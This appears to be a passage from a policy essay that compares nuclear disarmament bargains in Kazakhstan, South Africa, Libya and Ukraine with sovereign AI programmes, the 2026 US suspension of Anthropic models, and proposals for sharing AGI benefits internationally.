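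The sale cannot explain why Kazakhstan renounced nuclear weapons, since Kazakhstan had already joined the NPT. The government had no use for the uranium, so a modest price was enough. The purchase reduced the risk of theft and left less material for any future government that wanted a bomb. Such purchases can be very good value even though they have no effect on demand for nuclear weapons.

### South Africa asked for nothing

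South Africa had intended its bombs mainly to get Western help. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, officials planned to first hint at the weapons, then reveal them privately to Western governments, and finally test one if nobody responded. The threat receded in December 1988, when Cuba agreed to withdraw its roughly 50,000 troops from Angola and South Africa agreed to independence for Namibia.

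F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear devices in February 1990. Workers melted down the uranium, and the government destroyed most of the programme's records. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. He said then that a deterrent had become superfluous because the war in Angola had ended, Namibia had become independent and the Cold War was over.

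Domestic politics is the main alternative explanation. In the month he ordered the dismantling, de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. Many observers suspect that the white government did not want a black-led successor to inherit the bomb. The hurry, the secrecy and the destruction of records fit this explanation well, but de Klerk had good reason not to admit to this motive. The foreign threat and white rule were ending at almost the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

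The secrecy does show that de Klerk was not trying to trade the weapons for concessions, because a government that denies having any bombs cannot ask for something in return for giving them up. Ukraine's politicians talked openly about their arsenal, which helped Ukraine get more in return.

De Klerk hoped to gain from disarming, and said that the bomb had become an obstacle to South Africa's foreign relations. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT. But the American sanctions law of 1986 set conditions about apartheid, such as freeing political prisoners and repealing racial laws, so the timing does not show that the sanctions were lifted in exchange for disarming. Once apartheid was ending and was no longer enough to keep the sanctions in place, the bomb became one of the remaining barriers to normal trade.

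### Libya's bargain of 2003

When Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003, it had many centrifuge parts, a few assembled machines and a bomb design, all bought from A. Q. Khan's network, but it was still far from building a bomb. Muammar Gaddafi had wanted one for more than 30 years, partly because of his hostility to Israel and the United States. In return for giving up the programme, he wanted an end to sanctions, foreign investment in Libya's oil industry and some confidence that the United States would leave him in power.

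President George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, as the war was about to begin, and Gaddafi announced the decision six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. In October, American and allied officials had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Gaddafi knew they had evidence against him.

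Martin Indyk, who had taken part in earlier talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, disagreed. He wrote in 2004 that Libyan representatives had offered in secret talks in 1999 to give up their weapons programmes. Washington put the offer aside because it first wanted a settlement over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. But in 2000 Libya ordered thousands of more advanced centrifuges from Khan's network. Gaddafi may not have meant the offer, or he may have been building up the programme to have something to trade.

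The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock attribute the outcome to a combination of pressure and reward. They argue that the United States and Britain succeeded because they asked Libya to change its policies rather than its government, matched Libyan concessions with their own, and made credible threats when Libya's economy badly needed foreign trade. This explanation fits the sequence of events better than the Iraq war alone, though the war may still explain why Gaddafi settled in 2003 and not several years later.

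The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Libya in September 2003 because Libya had accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing, so this was not a reward for giving up its weapons programme. The United States removed most of its own sanctions in 2004, after Libya let American and British teams take away the programme's equipment, and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Libya received much less civilian nuclear help. France signed a memorandum in 2007 about a reactor to desalinate seawater, but it was never built. The United States discussed a regional centre for nuclear medicine, but the project made little progress. In late 2009 Libya delayed for about a month the removal of its last few kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which were in used fuel from its research reactor. According to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published, Gaddafi's son Saif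 al-Islam complained about slow progress on the medical centre and on arms purchases. The uranium was shipped to Russia that December.

In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which were attacking an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point. People still make this argument. The Khaleej Times opinion article *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) warns that a Ukrainian peace without security guarantees would give Iranians who want to leave the NPT their best example since Libya.

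The comparison overstates what Gaddafi gave up, since Libya had little prospect of a working bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. But if leaders elsewhere still conclude that disarmed governments are easier to attack, they will value a bomb more highly and trust the next offer less, even if sanctions relief arrives on time.

### Did civilian nuclear benefits matter?

None of the four countries received a power reactor in return for disarming. Only Ukraine received civilian nuclear supplies of much value, and it probably did not matter that these were nuclear. American officials first suggested that Russia pay for the uranium by cancelling gas debts. Russia preferred to send reactor fuel, although it later cancelled debt to pay for the tactical warheads. Fuel and debt relief were therefore close substitutes, and both compensated Ukraine for what it considered its property.

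The fuel had a symbolic value that cancelled debts might not have matched. Budjeryn says that by exchanging it for the warheads, Russia and the United States recognised that Ukraine had something to give up. She thinks this recognition mattered to Kyiv as much as the fuel. It met a wish for equal standing with Russia, which was one of Ukraine's motives for claiming the weapons.

Ukraine's dependence on Russian reactor fuel may have mattered more than the gift. Its reactors supplied about a third of its electricity. The statement's annex said that an IAEA agreement covering all of Ukraine's nuclear activities would allow "the unimpeded export" of fuel from Russia. Ukraine could hardly have accepted such an agreement while keeping nuclear weapons, so keeping them would have put its fuel supply at risk. Pifer's account does not give this as a reason for Kyiv's decision, however, and Ukraine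 also depended on Russia for gas.

South Africa's nuclear gains from joining the NPT were mostly commercial. It exported uranium, which a 1986 American law had barred from the United States, and its atomic agency wanted foreign customers and partners. The government kept about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, much of it from the dismantled bombs, and used some to produce medical isotopes in its American-supplied research reactor. President Barack Obama later pressed South Africa to give up the material, reportedly offering low-enriched uranium in exchange, but it refused.

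## Do governments with access to foreign AI models still build their own?

Since 2023, most governments have been able to buy access to the best American AI models over the internet and download somewhat weaker ones for free. This arrangement is looser than the NPT's bargain because no supplier asked them to renounce anything in return, but it still offers an early test of the satisfaction premise. A government that only wants the benefits of AI has little reason to pay for its own model, yet several have done so. They call the result sovereign AI, a loose term for state-backed efforts to own or control AI models, computing power or data at home.

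### What governments are paying for

Few of these programmes aim to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Even fewer aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all cognitive work. In the table, GPUs are the chips developers use to train models, and parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The number of parameters is a rough guide to a model's size.

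| Programme | Main aim | Money or computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, from 2025 | A national model, and since 2026 a frontier model too | 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) for the frontier effort in 2027 | K-EXAONE, A.X, Solar Open, Motif |
| United Kingdom, from 2026 | British AI companies, and models for defence and regulated industries | £500 million fund | Lumen Sovereign, due by the end of 2026 |
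| India, from 2024 | Models in Indian languages and cheap shared computing | About $1.25 billion over five years | Sarvam, up to 105 billion parameters |
| United Arab Emirates, from 2023 | Open models, some in Arabic, and a place as a host of data centres | State research funds | Falcon |
| Switzerland, from 2023 | A fully open model in many languages | Time on the public Alps supercomputer | Apertus, up to 70 billion parameters |
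| European Union, from 2025 | Data centres on European soil | €20 billion planned for the largest sites | Private ones, such as those of France's Mistral |

Governments with good access to foreign models may still have some of these aims, because foreign models don't meet them. American companies serve many Indian languages less well than English. Unlike the leading American companies, the Swiss universities behind Apertus published their model's training data and methods so that outsiders could check them.

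South Korea's models come closest to the frontier but are still well behind. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a common yardstick, combines a model's scores on a set of difficult tests. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports results that the South Korean science ministry announced in August 2026. The best Korean model scored 47, 16 points below the world leader's 63. Only American, Chinese and Korean models had passed 40, so every other country's best model trailed the leader by at least 23 points. The ministry had an interest in a flattering comparison, and these gaps will soon be out of date because Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time.

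### South Korea raises its target

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). Five teams entered. The government dropped two of them in January 2026, including Naver Cloud, which faced allegations that it had used foreign technology (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The government's objection to foreign technology suggests that it wanted a domestically built model as well as a high-performing one.

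In August the ministry also eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined later. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47, while the other three scored 37, 35 and 31. The 16-point gap that the ministry announced was therefore between the leader and the model it had just eliminated, and the best remaining model was 26 points behind. Benchmark tests counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) quotes the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that Motif was less usable and less applicable than its rivals. He was choosing a model for Korean factories and offices, a reasonable aim but a different one from catching up with the leader.

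The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, already thought the national model was not enough. On 29 May 2026 he said it was time for South Korea to try to build a frontier model on equal terms with the United States and China (머니투데이's *배경훈 "韓 '미토스' 만들 수 있어…AI 인프라 투자 가속해야"*, 2026). He compared Korean efforts with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had unveiled in April. Mythos could find software weaknesses and plan how to exploit them at an expert's level, and Anthropic had at first offered it only to a small group of customers.

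On 2 December, South Korea's parliament approved the science ministry's AI budget for 2027. The ministry will spend 9.4 trillion won, about 85 per cent more than in 2026, including 4.6 trillion on a top-tier Korean model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The September proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs and 800 billion for training data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). More than four-fifths of the money for the model would therefore buy chips from an American company, and Washington can restrict chips as well as models. South Korea would be replacing its dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. This may still be worthwhile, since GPUs in Korean data centres would keep working after a cut-off, much as the training and reactors from Atoms for Peace stayed with the countries that received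 them.

The two Korean efforts now overlap. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to choose two finalists for the national model in February 2027 and start the frontier programme in March. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeded, and he doubted that the older project was still needed. In September the government was reviewing whether to hold the older project's last round, though Bae insists that the project will continue. If South Korea drops it, it will be because its goal had become too modest. Nobody in the government has argued that foreign models make a Korean one unnecessary.

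### Eighteen days without two models

Foreign customers had received earlier warnings that American supply could be restricted. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would block requests from China and other countries it did not serve. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced ceilings on chip exports to most of the world, including India, Switzerland and the Emirates, but exempted about eighteen close partners. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 before it took effect. Until 2026, however, no American ally had lost access to a leading model it was already using.

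On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, while its other models kept working. Officials cited national security. Anthropic believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, which it considered a minor flaw. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

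The US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after they began (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had first accepted security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. For a few days, selected American organisations could use the strongest model while foreigners could not.

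Unlike a threat to cut off reactor fuel, the order could not restrain foreign customers, because it did not depend on what they did. In 1975 South Korea could keep its loan and its Canadian reactor by giving up the French reprocessing plant. In 2026 no foreign customer could have kept Fable 5 by behaving differently, because the quarrel was between Washington and an American company over that company's safeguards. The order therefore had no leverage effect and only made the supply look unreliable.

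South Korea's government drew that conclusion. On 16 July President Lee Jae Myung compared the country's position to having someone else guard your front gate, when that guard might take offence, throw the gate open and leave. He told ministers to plan as if access to Mythos would be blocked (OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"*). Bae told the same meeting that the national model could not meet such a threat. He was asking for money, and optimistically estimated that 10,000 GPUs would let Korean companies match Mythos, when each team had about 750. According to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (September 2026), he wanted a sovereign frontier model to keep South Korea from becoming subordinate to other nations.

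The American order cannot have prompted the Korean plan, since Bae had called for a frontier model two weeks earlier, but it probably helped him get the budget. The release of Mythos in April may have mattered more. Such a model makes its holders better at attacking networks and leaves defenders without one exposed, and South Korea could not freely buy it. This is close to Sagan's security model, and cheap access to ordinary chatbots does not reduce that threat.

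Other governments reacted less strongly. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron asked whether Britain's reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical weakness. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that Britain wanted to build "technologies that no one else can do without". Her aim was to give Britain something it could withhold in return, which would not require a British frontier model. The European Commission had published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act earlier that June. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes one of the act's aims as preventing foreign states from controlling the EU's access to important AI, and expected Brussels to feel vindicated.

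Companies that sell alternatives also welcomed the lesson. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that the United States would not use this leverage (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026). He may well be right, but his company could gain customers if others agreed with him.

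### Downloading instead of building

A government that fears losing access to foreign models can download an open-weight model for less than it would cost to build one. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody abroad can switch it off. A downloaded copy is rather like a reserve of reactor fuel that never runs out. South Korea's science ministry ranked Motif's model sixth in the world among open-weight models, so the country could have downloaded the five ranked above it.

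The value of a home-built model as insurance can be put roughly as

saving per year = q × d × (s − f) × V

V is what a country gains in a year from the best foreign model, q is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, and d is the cut-off's length in years. The home model could replace a share s of the lost benefit, and the best remaining alternative a share f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $10 billion, s is 0.6, and an 18-day cut-off happens every year, so q is 1 and d is about 0.05. With no alternative, the home model saves about $300 million a year. If a downloaded model could replace 0.65 of the lost benefit, more than the home model could, the home model saves nothing, however long the cut-off lasts. In June 2026 the alternatives were better still, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working.

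The arithmetic leaves out some good reasons to build. A downloaded model becomes outdated, and f will fall if the American and Chinese companies that publish the best models stop publishing them. A country without experienced engineers could not then catch up quickly. A foreign model may also carry its makers' censorship or a hidden flaw, and cyber defence may need a model as strong as the attacker's. Except for cyber defence, these are reasons to keep the ability to train models more than to own any particular one, and that ability is similar to nuclear latency.

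Open models also make national programmes cheaper to start, which is an AI version of the temptation effect. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and India's Sarvam adapted a model from Mistral before releasing its own. Opinions differ on whether such a model counts as sovereign. South Korea's contest was strict about foreign technology. The British company Cosine likewise stresses that it is not adapting an existing open model for Lumen Sovereign, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026).

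### Governments that preferred to buy

Britain comes closest to being a government that gave up building its own AI models because it had access to foreign ones. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce meant partly to secure "sovereign capabilities" in large AI models. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which mainly tests models built by companies, most of them American. The government could do this work with access alone, without a British model. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, but budgets explain that decision better than satisfaction with foreign models does. The government said its predecessor had never funded the projects, and the following year it revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

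British interest in home-grown AI returned in 2026, before the American order. Launching the £500 million Sovereign AI fund on 16 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The fund invests in start-ups and offers each one up to 1 million hours of GPU time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The 10,000 GPUs South Korea plans to buy would provide that much time in about four days, so the fund is not paying for a frontier model.

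Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but its intended work includes checking bank customers' identities, reviewing legal documents and testing computer security inside organisations that cannot send their data abroad. In December, the first contracts under a separate £180 million scheme went to one company that will help the armed forces run AI across their systems and another that will make the state's computing cheaper (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*). Britain is mostly paying for control over data and for a larger domestic industry.

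The Emirates chose partnership more openly. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A year later the Emirates and the United States announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a main customer. The terms resemble those of the two countries' 2009 nuclear agreement. The Emirates still releases its own Falcon models, so buying did not end its wish to build. Saudi Arabia has followed a similar course since 2025 through Humain, a state-owned company that buys American chips and develops an Arabic model. Both governments want the computers on their own soil, which would give them bargaining power if relations with the United States soured.

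Partnership also has risks. In April 2026, OpenAI paused a planned data centre in north-east England, citing British energy costs as one reason. Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal* reported the pause alongside two British companies' plan to train their own models, the largest with about 256 billion parameters. It said the leading American models would probably outperform them.

### Lowered, raised or redirected?

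Access to foreign models seems to have satisfied many ordinary users in South Korea. 김 quotes Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, who wants the state to become the first customer of Korean AI companies because those with good technology still struggle to find buyers. The state is creating some of that demand, with 250 billion won in 2027 for a free public chatbot that must run on Korean models. Korean models would hardly need this support if Korean users preferred them.

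Most governments have not tried to build a leading model. Bae cited a Stanford University count in which American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 8. Most other countries could be absent because access to foreign models satisfied them, or because they lacked the money, chips and engineers, just as most countries without a bomb could not easily have built one.

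Among governments that started programmes, good access mainly redirected demand towards languages, data centres, safety testing and control over data. South Korea is the clearest case of demand rising, and it rose while access was getting worse and the best models were becoming more dangerous. Either change could explain the rise, and so could a wish to support Korean industry, which has motivated the project since 2025. Bae also gave his reasons while seeking a larger budget, so he had a strong incentive to stress foreign threats.

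The evidence covers less than four years, and researchers still disagree about what causes nuclear programmes after studying half a century of them. There is also no good comparison group of countries without access. OpenAI and Anthropic have never officially served China, which has by far the strongest AI industry outside the United States. But China would very probably have built its own models anyway, because it had large technology companies, many trained researchers and a government that wanted technological independence long before ChatGPT appeared.

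## Would shared AI benefits forestall rival national AGI programmes?

Several writers want to replace today's loose trade in AI access with a bargain in which countries share the gains from advanced AI and accept limits on building it. Some model this bargain on Atoms for Peace or the NPT.

### What each proposal offers

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe named his 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched an agency like the IAEA and a treaty on computer chips like the NPT. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the AI research group Forethought, describes an AGI project that a few democracies would found and largely own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather let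 foreigners buy shares in the companies that build AGI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares what governments and companies could share, without settling on one bargain.

| Proposal | Who would benefit | What they would get | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | States that join a US-led coalition | Benefits that offset the cost of regulation | Unregulated frontier AI, and exports that help outsiders build dangerous models |
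| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | States whose AI rules pass inspection | Advanced chips, and help with skills and computing | Unsupervised training of frontier models |
| Forethought's joint project | Members, and non-members "in good standing" | Profits and hosted access, plus votes and chips for members | Training large models without the project's approval |
| Bostrom's open investment | Anyone who buys shares | Profits and some votes | The purchase price |
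| Dennis and colleagues' options | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Computing power, training, data, access or income | Depends on the terms |

Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, a country could still run its own AGI programme if it followed the rules. Only Forethought's plan comes close to the NPT's central promise, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons altogether.

Forethought modelled its design on Intelsat, an international satellite network founded in 1964. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, and would have to accept checks that the model could not automate much AI research. That limit is about fifty times what Belfield says OpenAI used to train GPT-4.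 Non-members would stay in good standing by respecting the same limit and not attacking members. Any country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. All countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the 10 per cent would be worth about $12 per person worldwide. A country of 5 million people would get about $58 per person, and India about $6.

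Washington could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, including when to release a model and whether a country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Washington cut off a customer by order in June 2026, and it could not use its votes in the project to do the same. But half the project's computers would be on American soil and subject to American law.

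Bostrom's plan, which needs no treaty, would let foreign governments, including America's rivals, buy shares in a leading AI company, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Washington would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

### Which benefits would help build a rival?

Like nuclear fuel and nuclear training, AI benefits differ in how easily a supplier can withdraw them.

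| Benefit | Capacity it spreads | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Little directly, but it can buy chips | Future payments only | Debt relief for Ukraine |
| Hosted access | Little, apart from copying and help with research | At once | Electricity from a foreign power station |
| Model weights | A working system that engineers can adapt | No | A reactor with fuel for life |
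| Rented computing time | Some, while it lasts | At once | Enrichment in a foreign plant |
| Chips | The means to train a rival model | Only the next generation | An enrichment plant |
| Training of staff | Lasting skills, if the staff stay | No | The school at Argonne |

Sharing income spreads the least capacity to build AGI, and recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most. That could include chips, so a supplier that shares income while chips remain on sale may fund a rival programme. Income would satisfy leaders who want AGI mainly for economic growth, but it would do little to reassure those who fear another country's AI.

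With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers and customers send it requests over the internet. This spreads less capacity than a research reactor did, because no equipment or material changes hands. It also gives the provider the strongest leverage, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests and cut a customer off the same day. That leverage makes governments reluctant to rely on hosted access, as South Korea's reaction to the June order suggests.

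Hosted access leaks some capacity, because a customer can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent a few hundred dollars on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and used them to turn a small Meta model into a passable chatbot. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

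Like used reactor fuel, these answers are a by-product that is valuable to those equipped to use it. A government gains little from collecting them unless it has a large group of chips, a model to start from and skilled engineers. With these, it can catch up more cheaply, but copying alone is a poor way to overtake the leader because the government is learning from a model that already exists. Some reactor suppliers take used fuel back, but AI providers cannot take back answers. They can only watch for customers who send suspiciously many requests, and a determined customer can spread requests over many accounts.

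Unlike electricity from a reactor, which does not help engineers design a bomb, a model that writes software well also helps engineers who are building a rival AGI. Forethought's draft treaty would require checks that models trained by members cannot automate much AI research. The project would need a similar rule for the models it sells.

Sharing model weights, or trained parameters, does the most to satisfy a recipient's wish for independence, but it leaves the supplier no leverage. Engineers can adapt a downloaded model, as they have in Abu Dhabi and India, without learning to train its successor from scratch.

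Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, and chips are the closest counterpart to an enrichment plant. Chips bought to run a health service's AI can often be used to train a new model. The buyer keeps them if it falls out with the supplier, but they become outdated within a few years, so the supplier can still apply pressure by withholding the next generation. Belfield describes ways to increase the supplier's control, such as limiting how fast chips exchange data so that nobody can link them into a large training cluster, or making them stop working without regular digital approval.

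Dennis and colleagues say that such controls need much more research. They also warn that outside monitoring could undermine the independence that sharing chips is meant to provide. A black-box enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would raise the same problem. Renting out computing time is safer for the supplier, which can check what customers do and stop them.

Training AI researchers is as hard to reverse as the nuclear training at Argonne was. But AI researchers often emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A training scheme may therefore add more staff to the leading companies than to a national programme.

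All these inputs are most useful in combination. Dennis and colleagues treat that as an obstacle to sharing, since chips do little for a country without engineers or reliable electricity. A supplier worried about rivals also has reason to consider what the recipient already has, because ten thousand chips would do far more for a South Korean programme than for a country with no AI laboratory.

### When the benefit and the danger come from one system

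A country could run light-water reactors on imported fuel for decades without coming close to a bomb. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate. Bostrom points out that a general system not designed for war could still plan logistics, operate drones, develop weapons and attack networks. Very fast economic growth from AI would also shift the military balance.

He therefore expects the American government to restrict foreign sales of the best systems, and possibly sales to its own citizens. Dennis and colleagues likewise think sharing will be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. Recipients might then get an older model while fearing what the newest one could do to them.

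Suppliers could instead share narrow tools, such as AI that helps diagnose disease or improve harvests. These meet real needs but don't protect against hacking. Sharing defensive tools would do more to ease fears of hacking. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions, but few AI tools are as purely defensive, since a model that finds weaknesses in its owner's software can usually find them in other people's.

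### The fear of arriving too late

France tested its first bomb fifteen years after the United States and still got a deterrent, because a fairly small arsenal can deter an attack. A country that developed AGI late might gain much less. If AI systems speed up research on their successors, the leader's advantage could grow until nobody could catch up. Forethought warns that countries outside the leading project risk "total disempowerment". A government that believes this cannot safely wait to see whether its supplier keeps its promises.

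Forethought expects this fear to make countries join, since most could not win alone. But joining protects them only if they can stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

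The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that Washington might not accept the switches and suggests letting each founder destroy only the chips it owns. Bostrom mentions a cruder safeguard, in which other governments could seize the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its word. These data centres would be a physical guarantee, as North Korea may have hoped its promised reactors would be, but most countries would not have one.

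The fear may also be exaggerated. In the newsletter version, the writer had become less sure that an international project was desirable, partly because AI might speed up its own development less than expected. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best freely available models were fairly close to the best closed ones. As long as that is true, a country loses less by waiting.

### Could anyone detect a rival programme?

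Belfield thinks frontier AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns these chips. He also expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

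Some critics object to the nuclear comparison because software is intangible. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, since training one takes buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity. His reply does not cover theft, because a thief could copy a finished model without building anything inspectors might notice.

Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or to spread the work over many sites. Uranium enrichment went through a similar change when centrifuges let governments build plants much smaller than those of 1946 and hide them.

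A fixed limit of 10^27 operations has the same weakness. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^26 after three years, and its developer would not have to declare it. Forethought's draft lets the project change the limit, but the project would first have to learn of the new methods, which a rival would probably keep secret.

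### Companies own what governments would share

Eisenhower could set aside uranium for foreign use because the American government owned it. The leading American AI models belong to companies, and Washington can block their export more easily than it can give them away. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies would share much of their profits voluntarily. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to donate part of any extraordinary future profits. But directors have duties to shareholders, and OpenAI has since dropped its cap on investors' returns.

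Governments could tax AI companies and spend the money on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Recipients would therefore have good reason to doubt a promise of much more aid.

Bostrom thinks private ownership is an advantage, because the laws that protect shareholders already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up. Foreign officials and investors who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a rival programme or an act of sabotage. This resembles the argument that managers of nuclear power companies favour restraint because they depend on foreign suppliers. Nobody has tested whether shareholders would act this way over AI, and security officials might prevail over them. American law also lets the government block foreign stakes or limit their voting rights, and the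 government would be most tempted to do so when the shares mattered most.

### What would it take to keep a state out?

Under the earlier inequality, a government starts a programme when pB is greater than C + qL. For AGI, L can stand for the shared benefits a government would lose if others discovered its programme. Those benefits must be worth at least (pB − C) ÷ q to deter the government from starting one.

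In the table, q, the chance of discovery, is 1. B, the value of having the leading system, is 100, or 200 if the country's leaders also fear being permanently subordinate to whoever builds it first. All the numbers are invented.

| Country | Chance of success (p) | Cost (C) | Benefits needed if B is 100 | Benefits needed if B is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power with hosted access | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
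| The same country after receiving chips and training | 0.06 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Great power | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

If the chance of discovery were only 50%, every figure would double. The figures would double again if leaders thought the supplier had only a 50% chance of delivering. A frightened great power would then need benefits worth 280, more than it would gain from having the system itself.

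Chips and training make it harder to keep a middle power out of the race, because they raise its chance of success. Dennis and colleagues similarly distinguish sharing income, which makes losing a race less harmful, from sharing technology, which can narrow the gap and tempt a country to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Forethought's eight smaller founders would receive shares of just under 2 per cent each on average, and would have to pay for them. In the example, even a free share of that size would satisfy a middle power only if it did not fear subordination. Members of the project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A government that believed the promise would value having its own AGI less, which might do more to forestall a rival programme than a larger share of the profits would.

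Bostrom concedes that owning shares is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their AGI efforts, though it might reduce their urgency. He thinks great powers might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. Forethought would encourage China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, but China could not outvote the United States. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to begin without China. The NPT is a poor precedent because it let five states keep their bombs, so it doesn't show whether civilian benefits could persuade a great power to give up its own.

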